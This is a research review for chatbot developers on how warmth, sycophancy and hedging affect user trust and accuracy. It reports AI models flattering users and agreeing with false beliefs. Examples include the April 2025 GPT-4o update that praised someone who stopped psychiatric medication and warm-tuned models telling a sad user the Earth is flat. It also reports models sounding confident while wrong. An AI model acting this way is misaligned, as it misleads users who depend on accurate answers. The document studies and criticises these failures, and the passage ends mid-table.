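*Personalized to Persuade* describes an experiment in which 407 people in the United Kingdom considered a question with no right answer. A fictional city called Harborview is considering an automatic flood barrier, and experts recommend setting aside a budget for its risks, which would leave less money for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then questioned an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Afterwards, they decided on the budget and rated their confidence again.

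Every version of the assistant used the same pre-written arguments. The warm versions added emojis and praise for the user's question. Some versions also mentioned the user's job, studies or hobbies and used them in analogies to explain the arguments.

| Assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts | Initial approvers who switched to rejecting the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 11.5 points | 60% |
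| Warm | 4.0 points | 58% |
| Neutral, with references to the user's background | 4.4 points | 54% |
| Warm, with references to the user's background | 8.2 points | 56% |

Warmth alone cut the assistant's persuasiveness by about 7 points (p = .031). But when the assistant also mentioned the user's background, warmth seemed to raise persuasiveness by about 4 points, although this could be chance. Averaged over both situations, warmth lowered persuasiveness by 1.9 points, which could easily be chance (p = .43). The experiment therefore doesn't show that warmth makes assistants less persuasive in general.

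The 7-point drop is also hard to attribute to friendliness itself. The warm answers were no longer than the neutral ones, but they were easier to read, and the drop stopped being statistically significant once the analysis accounted for readability. Because the warm wording made the answers easier to read, the data can't separate the effect of warmth from that of readability.

Style made almost no difference to the decisions. Of the participants who first approved the budget, as the experts recommended, 57% switched after using one of the two neutral versions, and the same share switched after using one of the two warm ones. Only 9.5% of those who first rejected the budget switched to approving it, so the assistant's arguments probably caused most of the switching, though the experiment had no group that reconsidered without an assistant. For a developer, the persuasiveness of even a neutral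 assistant may matter more than the difference between styles.

### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

Much of the conflict disappears when we compare only what users decided in each experiment. In the flood experiment, the estimated effect of warmth on the switching rate was roughly zero, but with about 290 initial approvers, the true effect could be anything from an 11-point fall to an 11-point rise. In the trivia experiment, if the neutral rate was 40%, warmth raised agreement with wrong answers by between 1 and 25 points. A rise of about five points would fit both results.

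The drop in persuasiveness may have occurred because warmth works differently for facts and for judgements. A user with a factual question wants to know which source to believe, and may give a friendly one the benefit of the doubt. In the flood task, the assistant was trying to change people's minds, and its praise may have looked like a sales technique. *Personalized to Persuade* suggests this and cites earlier research in which competent but cold sources were more persuasive than warm but incompetent ones when the audience cared about accuracy.

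The best available evidence on subject matter gives this idea little support. Kadambi and colleagues had people talk to a chatbot about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships. People rated the chatbot as more human on the personal subjects than on the factual ones (4.1 against 3.3 on a seven-point scale), but their trust in it did not differ detectably. The chatbot wasn't arguing against anyone, though, so praise could still backfire when a chatbot is trying to persuade. Testing that would require using the same warm wording in persuasive and non-persuasive tasks.

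Emojis are another possible explanation. *Personalized to Persuade* cites research finding that emoticons lower perceived competence in formal settings, and a city budget is fairly formal. Participants trusted the warm assistant's honesty and lack of bias slightly less than the neutral one's (4.9 against 5.1 out of seven), but a gap this small could be chance. The other evidence goes against this explanation. The warm chatbot in the trivia experiment also used emojis, and people agreed with it more. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues detected no loss of perceived competence from a combination of features that included emojis and slang, and Kadambi and colleagues found that warmth slightly raised perceived competence. None of these studies tested emojis alone.

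The neutral chatbots may also have been warm already. On a seven-point scale with a midpoint of four, participants rated the warmth of the neutral chatbot in the trivia experiment at 4.8 and that of the plainest assistant in the flood experiment at 4.2, compared with 5.7 and 5.4 for the warm versions. In Kadambi and colleagues' study, nearly all of the gain in trust came between minimal and medium warmth, so experiments that start at medium may miss most of the effect. This could explain why the effects are small and hard to detect, but not why one was positive and the other negative. Warmth increased agreement in the trivia experiment, even though that experiment had the warmer neutral chatbot and the smaller difference in warmth.

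Chance is also a plausible explanation. Both headline results have p-values of about .03, and both weaken when the researchers pool their data.

### Conversation, empathy and personality

Three other studies add something about how a friendly manner might work, although two of them measured only what people said about the chatbot.

Liao and Sundar gave people false health information in a more or less conversational style, and the conversational version won more trust. Many people assume that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements or detect emotions. The conversational style made people less likely to have this assumption in mind, and their trust rose as a result. On this account, a chatty manner removes a reason for doubt. A user who is no longer thinking of the chatbot as a machine may also stop thinking about how machines fail.

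The experiment also tested three safeguards: a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, a mandatory verification button, and an optional one. According to McVerry, the icon alone wasn't enough. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and nearly half of those given the optional button clicked it. People who choose to click may be more sceptical to begin with, but this can't explain the effect of the mandatory button.

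A company that wants a chatty assistant could therefore add a verification button rather than rely on a line of small print. But every answer in the experiment was false, so any loss of trust was an improvement. The experiment can't show whether the buttons would also make people doubt true answers.

In the other half of their study, Kadambi and colleagues had 57 people rate a chatbot that showed varying levels of two kinds of empathy. Cognitive empathy means working out what someone is thinking or feeling, as in "It sounds as though the deadline worries you more than the essay". Affective empathy means sharing the feeling, as in "That makes me anxious too". Going from minimal to maximal cognitive empathy raised trust by 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. Affective empathy had no detectable effect on trust, but it raised ratings of how human the chatbot seemed by about 0.5 points.

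This would let developers show users that the chatbot has understood them without pretending that it has feelings. But the two settings didn't cleanly separate the two kinds of empathy. The cognitive setting raised ratings of cognitive empathy by 0.3 points, less than the affective setting did (0.5), and it raised ratings of competence by 0.8. Participants may simply have trusted the chatbot more because its answers seemed more capable.

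*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) is the study that people cite most readily against friendly chatbots. Participants played investors with particular preferences, such as steady dividends. They discussed four shares with an AI adviser and ranked them, once with an extroverted adviser and once with a conscientious one. The researchers then compared each ranking with a financial expert's, on a scale where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no relation. Participants scored 0.26 on average with the conscientious adviser and 0.12 with the extroverted one, but they were more willing to use the extroverted one again (5.5 against 4.9 out of seven, p = .005).

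Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that users preferred and emotionally trusted an adviser that gave worse advice. The evidence is weak, because only 31 people took part and the paper doesn't mark the difference in scores as statistically significant. Emotional trust, which meant feeling content to rely on the adviser, was detectably higher only when both advisers had correctly understood the investor's preferences. Judging from the printed averages, this comparison included only 17 people. Participants trusted the two advisers' competence about equally.

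The study also didn't hold the advice fixed. The instructions for the extroverted adviser specified low conscientiousness as well as high extroversion and agreeableness, so the model may have given careless advice because it was told to be careless. A company could easily repeat this mistake by writing a "fun, spontaneous" persona without checking how it affects the answers.

In a companion experiment, an adviser that knew the investor's preferences led to better rankings than one that didn't (0.31 against 0.11), but participants rated the two about equally on almost everything, including trust. If people can't tell good advice from bad, they may choose an adviser by its manner.

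### Where more warmth may help

The trivia experiment also provides some evidence for a warm tone, because some participants trusted the chatbot too little. Thirty-one of the 199 said they distrusted chatbots by default. Those who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot often rejected its answer even when it was right.

Warmth could help more when users reject more right answers. Yazan and colleagues estimated that it nearly doubles the odds of accepting a right answer, though the estimate just missed statistical significance. If the estimate is right, users who accept 60% of right answers would accept 74% with a warmer system, while users who already accept 95% would accept about 97%. Wary users of an accurate system therefore have much more to gain than people who already believe nearly everything it tells them. A service that answers vaccination questions from text that doctors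 have checked might be a better candidate for warmth than a general chatbot with enthusiastic users. But warmth would also make wary users accept more of the system's remaining errors.

Warmth may also fail to persuade sceptics. Of the seven participants who mentioned it, three said it had increased their trust and four thought less of the chatbot for it. One of the four complained that the chatbot was "frequently incorrect despite its very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor".

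Warmth may also keep people talking when they need help. In *Who Cares?* (2026), Branch and Covaci had the same model answer three requests for help, each in both an empathetic and a plain style. One request came from a fictional person in acute distress who didn't want to call anyone. Both replies urged the person to contact a crisis service and offered to help write a message to someone they trusted. The empathetic one also thanked the person for speaking up and offered to stay in the conversation. Branch and Covaci argue that this could keep someone engaged long enough to accept human help, but that "I can stay with you" implies a promise the chatbot can't keep once the session ends. They suggest a brief acknowledgement followed by clear directions to human support.

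Branch and Covaci's general rule is that a chatbot shouldn't sound like something it can't be. When a government chatbot tells a rejected applicant "I'm sorry you're dealing with that", it sounds like an ally, although it speaks for the office that rejected the application. They also describe an earlier study of a vaccination chatbot, in which supportive wording made users feel less free to make their own decisions when the chatbot often failed to answer. Branch and Covaci tested none of their own examples on users, so those examples are arguments about what might happen.

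The argument for a plain style is strongest for people who may not be able to tell a chatbot from a person. In the third example, a user with possible dementia says that the chatbot sounds like their daughter and asks it to come over. Both replies say that it can't, but the empathetic one also offers to stay while the user calls someone. Most adults can find a chatbot comforting and still remember what it is, but someone with a cognitive impairment may feel comforted without taking in that the chatbot can't visit. For such users, Branch and Covaci recommend plain wording by default, with warmth only where the person clearly understands that they are talking to a machine.

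## When a friendly style changes the answers

Most of the experiments on warmth compared warm and plain versions of an answer whose content researchers had fixed in advance. A company can't do this for a live product, because the model writes each reply. The developer has to train or instruct the model to be warmer, which may change its answers as well as its wording. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) found that five models made more mistakes after training on warm replies. The increase was largest when users sounded sad or had stated a wrong belief.

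### Why tone and content may not separate

Language models learn to write from human text, and Ibrahim and colleagues cite research showing that people soften hard truths and tell white lies to protect their relationships. In that text, a phrase like "I completely understand" may therefore come before agreement more often than before a correction. A model that learns to use such phrases more may also learn to agree more, without anyone intending it.

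Preference ratings can also favor agreement over accuracy. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Both human raters and reward models more often chose replies that matched the user's opinion, and they sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic reply to a correct one. Training a model to score well on these preferences sometimes made it less accurate.

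Even a slight preference can have a large effect, because training favours whatever scores best. Suppose that raters choose an agreeing reply over an equally good disagreeing one 55% of the time. A standard reward model turns this into a score advantage for agreement of

ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45) = 0.2

Training usually balances the score against a penalty for straying from the original model. If *β* is the weight of that penalty, the best balance multiplies the odds of agreeing by *e*^(0.2 ÷ *β*). With *β* = 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 7.4, so a model that agreed half the time before training would agree 88% of the time afterward. These numbers are invented, and real training rarely reaches the exact optimum, but the example shows how a slight bias in the ratings can become obvious in the product.

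### Training five models to be warmer

Ibrahim and colleagues started with about 100,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had donated to a public collection. They filtered out unsuitable material and sampled equally from six kinds of request, including factual questions, advice and requests that ChatGPT had refused. This gave them 1,617 conversations with 3,667 replies. They then told GPT-4o to rewrite every reply in a warmer style while preserving its exact meaning and factual accuracy, and compared 50 randomly chosen rewrites with the originals.

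They trained five models on the rewritten replies: a small and a large Llama model from Meta, one model each from Mistral and Qwen, and GPT-4o itself. This further training is called warmth fine-tuning. Warmth rose steeply during the first two epochs (complete passes through the training examples) and then levelled off, so the researchers compared each model after two epochs with its original version. They scored warmth by using an older model, GPT-2, to estimate how much more likely a reply was to follow "My friend said" than "The stranger said", and did the same with similar pairs of phrases. Human raters also found the new replies warmer.

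The original and warm models then answered the same four sets of questions. Three sets had 500 questions each, on trivia, common misconceptions and medicine, and the fourth had 125 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The researchers reworded the medical exam questions as everyday ones, so that a case about a 15-year-old boy became a question about "my brother". GPT-4o marked the answers, and the researchers checked a sample of its marks against human judgements.

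The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% across the question sets. Fine-tuning the models for warmth raised those rates by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.43 points after accounting for differences between models and question sets. Relative to the original rates, errors rose by about 60% on average, with the largest relative increases where the original models were seldom wrong.

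The researchers also repeated the questions with a sentence or two added about the user.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors after warmth fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 points |
| The question and how much was at stake | 7.4 points |
| The question and admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 points |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 points |
| The question and a wrong belief | 11 points |
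| The question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

Anger, happiness and closeness to the model made no detectable difference to the gap. In one example, a user says they have been feeling down about everything and think the Earth is flat. The original model replies that the Earth is a sphere. The warm model says how sorry it is and tells the user they are right.

The paper's abstract reports that error rates rose by 10 to 30 points, which seems inconsistent with the average increase of 7.43 points. The paper doesn't explain the range. The averages for the four question sets are all below 10, and the averages in the table exceed 10 only when the user is sad or has stated a wrong belief. The range therefore probably describes the worse combinations of model, question set and user message. For planning, 7.4 points is the better figure for an ordinary question and 12 for a question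 from someone upset.

Sycophancy also explains less of the increase than the paper's title might suggest. The warm models' error rates were about 7 percentage points higher than the originals' when the user expressed no opinion, and 11 points higher when the user stated a wrong one, so the wrong belief added only about 4 points. The other 7 are harder to explain, since a plain trivia question contains no opinion for the model to agree with. Ibrahim and colleagues leave the cause open.

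### Checking that warmth is the cause

Any further training can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the five models on the same replies rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and unemotional. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 below. They were consistently lower than the warm models', and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of comparisons. The training process itself is therefore unlikely to have caused the warm models' extra errors, although the cold and warm replies may have differed in more than warmth.

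Reply length explains very little of the warm models' lower accuracy. Their replies were shorter (734 characters on average, against 877), and longer replies were slightly more accurate, by 0.32 points per 100 characters. At that rate, the 143-character difference would account for about half a point. Adjusting for length lowered the estimated effect of warmth by about that much, from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

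The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics. The exception was the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge, so some of its extra mistakes may reflect lost ability. The models also refused harmful requests about as often as before. A company that ran only these checks before a release would have concluded that nothing was wrong.

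Using a system prompt to make a model warm doesn't reliably avoid the problem either. When the researchers instructed three of the original models to be warm, the effects were smaller and less consistent than after fine-tuning. But when users stated wrong beliefs, accuracy still fell by up to 14 points for the Qwen model and 12 for the large Llama model.

The study's definition of warmth makes the result somewhat less surprising. The rewriting added empathy, informal wording, inclusive pronouns such as "we", and "validating language". A model trained on thousands of examples of validating people may well validate their mistakes too. A developer who wants only a friendly greeting and a few emojis might see a smaller effect. Some rewrites may also have softened a correction despite the instructions. Even if all 50 checked rewrites were faithful, up to about 6% of the full set could have been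 faulty.

The five models date from 2024, so the size of the effect in newer ones is uncertain. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that commercial developers may use more sophisticated training methods, and that people may rarely mix personal disclosures with factual questions. They also say the study might understate the problem, because they trained the models on ordinary conversations rather than the intimate ones a companion app might use. They expect many makers of such apps to keep using simple fine-tuning like theirs. The result therefore applies most directly to a small company that takes an existing model and makes it friendlier.

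### How often chatbots side with the user

A chatbot can be sycophantic without making a factual claim. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the term social sycophancy for affirming users themselves, including their actions and self-image. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot replies "You did what's right for you", it has contradicted the user's statement but still told them what they probably hoped to hear.

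Cheng and colleagues gave eleven models 11,587 prompts and calculated

Action endorsement rate = replies that endorse the user's action ÷ replies that clearly endorse or disapprove of it

On 3,027 general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models did so 48% more often. Another 2,000 prompts came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. The other 6,560 prompts were statements about potentially harmful actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto work, and the models endorsed 47% of these.

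The paper's headline finding is that AI affirmed users "49% more often than humans". This appears to mean percentage points, since 49 is the average of 48, 51 and 47. A ratio would be impossible for the Reddit posts, because the researchers chose posts for which the human rate is zero. If the figure does mean percentage points, the models endorsed the user's action in about 87% of their clear replies to general requests for advice.

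These rates count only clear replies, and many replies neither endorsed nor criticised the user. For a typical model, the rate for general advice is based on 885 of 3,027 replies. In the paper's preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that counting the remaining replies in other ways still showed the models endorsing users far more than humans did. They ran the tests between March and August 2025 on models that included GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash.

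### What agreement does to users

Cheng and colleagues then tested how sycophancy affects people. In two experiments, 1,605 participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of four Reddit dilemmas and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In a third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed it to treat the user's actions as either "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or the opposite.

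In the third experiment, people who talked to the approving chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot's ability 8% more and its integrity 9% more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received disapproval.

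Tone made no detectable difference to these judgements. In one of the experiments, half of the replies sounded like a close friend and half like a machine, and people's views of who was right depended on the reply's verdict, not its warmth. Another experiment varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written the reply. They trusted it less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much, which is another case of trust being a poor guide to reliance.

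The experiments had no neutral chatbot for comparison; the researchers had found that people often read "neutral" replies as approval. The experiments measured only the difference between approval and condemnation, so we can't tell how much of that difference comes from approval making people more stubborn and how much from criticism making them more contrite. In the third experiment, nobody knows who was at fault, and some participants may have been right to feel vindicated.

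Braeden Hall and William Hart included an ordinary chatbot in an experiment published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026. According to Lee, 438 people each chose a relationship problem of their own and discussed it with one of three chatbots: one that validated their thinking, one that challenged it, and a popular model with its default behaviour. People liked and enjoyed the validating chatbot more and were keener to use it again. Those who used the challenging one felt they had learned more, and they wrote longer, more developed replies. The default chatbot had about the same effects as the validating one.

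Lee's account, on a Korean blog that its editors write with AI, gives no effect sizes, so it is hard to say how close "about the same" is. Hall and Hart also didn't measure whether anyone made a better decision. But other researchers have found the same default. For *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), researchers wanted a neutral version of GPT-4o. Omitting any instruction to agree wasn't enough, and they had to run each reply through a model again to remove the validating language. A developer who gives no instructions about agreement may therefore still get a fairly agreeable assistant.

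In a 2024 experiment by María Victoria Carro, sycophancy lowered participants' trust in an assistant. Those participants could verify its answers, but users can't look up who was right in a quarrel with a sister. Sycophancy may therefore reduce trust when users catch the chatbot being wrong and increase it when they can't.

Users often don't notice when a chatbot is being sycophantic. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices solved technical problems with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other. The novices' ratings of helpfulness and reliability suggested that most didn't notice the difference. One participant who did worse with the more sycophantic chatbot blamed their own questions. Another gave the less sycophantic chatbot a mistaken theory, which it correctly rejected. The participant kept believing the theory and rated the chatbot as unreliable for rejecting it.

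### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Within days, users were posting examples of ChatGPT's extravagant praise. It had congratulated someone who said they had stopped taking psychiatric medication, and had encouraged a plan to sell excrement on a stick. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. It published a short explanation the next day and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May.

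One cause was a new training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. According to Lee's summary of OpenAI's account, this signal weakened an existing one that had kept sycophancy in check, and user feedback tends to favour agreeable replies. OpenAI added that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations could make the effect stronger. All of this could happen without anyone at the company wanting a sycophantic chatbot.

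Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, which looked good, and a trial with a small share of users, who seemed to like the new version. But none of the tests it used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the test results and users' reactions were positive. It later called this the wrong decision.

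The company said it would add sycophancy to its release tests, give more weight to testers' impressions, and treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch even when the measurements looked good. These changes address this failure, but users caught it within days only because the flattery was so blatant. If the model had agreed with just a few more wrong beliefs than its predecessor, nobody might have complained.

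### Newer models

Companies now report progress on sycophancy when they release models. Anthropic stated that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored 70 to 85% lower than its predecessor on sycophancy and on encouraging users' delusions. Google said that Gemini 3, released the same month, was less sycophantic. Each company compared its new model with its own earlier ones on tests it had chosen. A relative figure like Anthropic's also doesn't show how often the model still behaves this way.

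*AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an outside study from late 2026 in which researchers kept repeating a false claim to each of seven models in the same chat. The most resistant model agreed with the claim in 0.08% of its replies and the least resistant in 12.3%. Some models switched unpredictably between accepting and rejecting the claim, so a user who asks once more for reassurance might get the wrong answer.

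A report by UNESCO and University College London found much weaker resistance. According to *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026), the report's researchers objected to correct answers that fifteen models had given to questions about climate change. All fifteen gave up a significant share of those answers, mostly at the first objection. Illingworth tried similar pressure on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in 27 conversations, and only ChatGPT gave way, after Illingworth claimed to be a scientist.

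These results don't necessarily conflict. Repeating a claim adds no new reason to believe it, but a supposed expert's objection might be a good reason to reconsider, and a model that never changed its answers could not correct its mistakes. SycEval, a 2025 benchmark, found an overall sycophancy rate of 58% across versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, but that figure includes cases where user pressure moved the model from a wrong answer to a right one. Developers comparing sycophancy scores should therefore look only at the changes that made the answer worse.

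### How this adds to complacency

Warmth can make a model wrong more often and make users more likely to accept its wrong answers, and the two effects multiply. In the earlier hypothetical example, a model was wrong on 5% of questions, and users adopted 40% of its wrong answers with a neutral style and 58% with a warm one. Suppose warmth fine-tuning also raises the model's error rate from 5% to 8%. This 60% rise matches the average relative increase in Ibrahim and colleagues' study.

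| Version | Model's error rate | Wrong answers that users adopt | Accepted errors per 1,000 questions | Users' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 5% | 40% | 20 | 87.0% |
| Warm wording, same answers | 5% | 58% | 29 | 92.3% |
| Warm wording after warmth fine-tuning | 8% | 58% | 46 | 90.0% |

Accepted errors more than double, from 20 to 46. Users' average accuracy is still higher than with the neutral style, so looking only at that average would miss this problem too. The calculation assumes that users are as likely to spot the new errors as the old ones. They might spot some more easily, or less easily if the errors match what they already believed.

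A higher error rate also means that users should check more. If a two-minute check can save an hour by catching an error, checking every answer is worthwhile when more than one answer in thirty is wrong. Someone using a model that errs once in forty answers can reasonably skip the checks. If warmth fine-tuning raises the error rate to one in twenty-five, the same person becomes complacent by continuing to skip them. They couldn't detect the change from the chatbot's manner, and they may well enjoy using it more.

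Sycophancy also removes a useful warning. When a chatbot disagrees with someone, they have a reason to check a claim that would seem settled if it had agreed. Suppose a man thinks he can safely take two painkillers together and asks a chatbot to confirm it. If the chatbot wrongly says yes, the answer sounds like independent support, though it may only repeat what he suggested. Cheng and colleagues found that participants often called sycophantic chatbots "objective", "fair" or "honest", and that advice had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective.

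### Training warmth and accuracy together

A developer might reply that a model can still be both warm and accurate. A good doctor can be kind and still tell a patient that a lump needs a biopsy, and a model could in principle learn from similar examples. Ibrahim and colleagues accept much of this. They don't claim that every method of making a model warmer will cause more errors, and they suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on the kind of "warm but honest" disagreement that skilled therapists might offer. They leave open whether either approach would work.

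Some evidence suggests that a chatbot's reply can be warm and critical at once, and that people will still listen to it. In an experiment by Cheng and colleagues that compared two tones, some replies told people, in the voice of a close friend, that they were in the wrong. GPT-4o wrote these without changing the verdict, and the friendly tone didn't detectably weaken their effect. It is harder to train a model to do this reliably with millions of people, many of whom are upset and mistaken in ways the developer didn't anticipate.

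Two studies suggest that training or instructions can also reduce sycophancy. In 2023, Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained models on a small set of artificial examples that taught them not to follow users' incorrect opinions. Sycophancy fell on new prompts, and the models' general test scores didn't drop. Lee describes a more recent test by Lorenzo de la Rosa and Vijay Madisetti at Georgia Tech, who ran 1,280 conversations between eight models and simulated users with delusional beliefs. Instructing the models not to reinforce beliefs just to please the user cut replies that affirmed a delusion by 73.8%, and having the models also check their own replies brought the reduction to 77%.

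Neither result shows that a model can become much warmer and stay as accurate, because both came from attempts to reduce agreement. The best direct evidence would come from repeating Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment with friendly rewrites that contain no validation and many examples of kind corrections. If errors stopped rising, the cause would be the kind of warmth trained in the original experiment. If errors still rose on plain trivia questions, the problem would be harder to fix, because better examples of disagreement wouldn't help.

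In the meantime, a developer can test a friendlier model for this before release. The test needs questions with known answers, each in several versions: alone, with a sentence expressing sadness, with a wrong belief, and with both. The original model and the warm one answer all of them. The extra sycophancy is then

(*W*₁ − *W*₀) − (*M*₁ − *M*₀)

where *W* is the warm model's error rate, *M* is the original model's, and the subscripts show whether the user stated a wrong belief (1) or none (0). Mistakes that a model makes either way cancel out. A positive result means that the warm model gives in to wrong beliefs more than the original did. The developer should also look at *W*₀ − *M*₀, since most of the damage in Ibrahim and colleagues' study appeared there.

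The test should include users who state a correct belief as well. Otherwise, a model that contradicted everybody would get an excellent score.

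## How confident to sound, how much to hedge and how long to write

A chatbot could warn users about its mistakes by sounding sure only when it is probably right, but most models do this badly. Hedges make people accept fewer wrong answers, but they can also make people reject right ones, so their value depends on which answers the chatbot hedges.

### Matching the wording to the odds

A model's wording is calibrated when the confidence it expresses matches the model's chance of being right. Suppose three models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right.

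| Model and wording | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Certainly" | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| B: "I'm not sure, but" | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| C: "Certainly" | 60 | 57 | 3 |
| C: "I'm not sure, but" | 40 | 13 | 27 |

Users who take "certainly" to mean a 95% chance will overestimate Model A's accuracy by 25 percentage points. Model B sounds more modest but is no more informative, so its users still have to check everything or nothing. Model C's users can check the 40 hedged answers and catch 27 of the 30 errors.

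Researchers use two measures to tell these models apart. For calibration error, they group the answers by stated confidence and calculate

Calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × |stated confidence − accuracy|)

For Model A this is |0.95 − 0.70| = 0.25. Model B could reduce its error to zero by writing "I'm 70% sure" before every answer, but its users still wouldn't know which answers to check. The second measure, AUC (area under the curve), detects this problem. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer sounds surer than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Models A and B score 0.5, which is no better than a coin toss, and Model C scores about 0.86.

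AUC probably matters more for preventing complacency. Regular users may eventually learn that a chatbot's "certainly" means 70%, but experience won't help them find the errors if every answer sounds equally confident.

### How well models do this now

Real models are closer to A than to C. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five openly available models 142 factual questions and recorded whether the models hedged without being asked to. They hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, for an AUC of 0.56. A user who checked only the hedged answers would miss about three quarters of the errors. The models had instructions to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged some hedging.

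Sadi and colleagues also asked each question with a crucial detail missing. For example, one question asked which tribe "this chief" belonged to without naming Geronimo. The models asked for the detail or declined to answer about a third of the time. Otherwise they guessed, and 52% of those answers were wrong, compared with 39% for the complete questions. They hedged their wrong guesses about as often as their other wrong answers (27% against 22%). They mentioned the missing detail or stated what they had assumed in only 5.7% of the answers they attempted.

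Training may partly explain why models sound too confident. According to *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, people prefer replies that sound certain, and training on their preferences teaches models to sound that way. Steyvers and colleagues suggest another cause, that a model writes its answer first and the explanation most likely to follow an answer is one that supports it. Sadi and colleagues cite a third explanation, that models learn to guess because most tests give no credit for admitting ignorance.

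### First-person and impersonal hedges

In September 2023, Kim, Liao and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on hedging, published as *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024). They gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. For one group, half the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, half began with an impersonal one, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". Participants could look up anything they liked.

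| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 81% | 75% | 78% | 58% |
| Answered correctly | 64% | 73% | 68% | 74% |
| Wanted to use the system (out of 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | n/a |

(The 58% in the last column is how often people without the AI happened to give the same answer.)

First-person hedges detectably lowered agreement and raised accuracy. Impersonal hedges had the same effects, but by amounts that might be due to chance. The two hedged groups didn't differ detectably from each other in agreement or accuracy, only in how much they wanted to use the system. The data therefore don't support the common conclusion that first-person hedges work and impersonal ones don't.

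Comparing hedged and unhedged answers within each group reverses the ranking. An impersonal hedge reduced agreement with the answer it introduced by 14 points, while a first-person hedge reduced it by 6, which wasn't statistically significant. The first-person group did well overall partly because its members were also more careful with unhedged answers. They answered about 74% of those questions correctly, compared with 64% in the group that saw no hedges.

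Perhaps "I'm not sure" makes people doubt the system, whereas "it's not clear" makes them doubt the particular answer. This fits what participants said when Kim and colleagues asked why the system expressed uncertainty. Among those who saw first-person hedges, 21% blamed the system's limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw impersonal ones. The impersonal group more often blamed hard questions or conflicting sources. If this is right, a first-person hedge suits a model that is unreliable in general and an impersonal one suits a generally reliable model that has reached a difficult point, though nobody has tested this directly.

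Kim and colleagues placed the hedges without regard to whether the answers were right, so the hedges didn't help readers tell which answers were wrong. They may have worked simply by slowing people down. Participants spent 2.2 minutes on questions with an impersonal hedge and 1.8 minutes on the rest, and those in the first-person group reported more internet searches after a hedge. Still, people who had no AI did best on the questions that the AI got wrong.

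The strength of the hedge matters too. In the experiment in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers that began "I am certain it's" 96% of the time and on those that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time. They relied on "I'm pretty sure it's" 52% of the time and "I'm pretty certain it's" 80% of the time, though a developer might treat the two phrases as synonyms. The exact figures are imprecise, because all the printed rates are multiples of 4%, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase.

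### Hedging the right answers

A more recent experiment, reported in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), tested what happens when hedges appear mostly on wrong answers. It used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and an AI model, GPT-4.1, tries to pick it from 24 similar ones. The person can't see which piece the model chose. The researchers showed 210 people moments from these games and asked whether they would accept each move or step in.

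| What people saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The model's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message plus a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The same, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The same, with hedges where the model was unsure | 60% | 50% |

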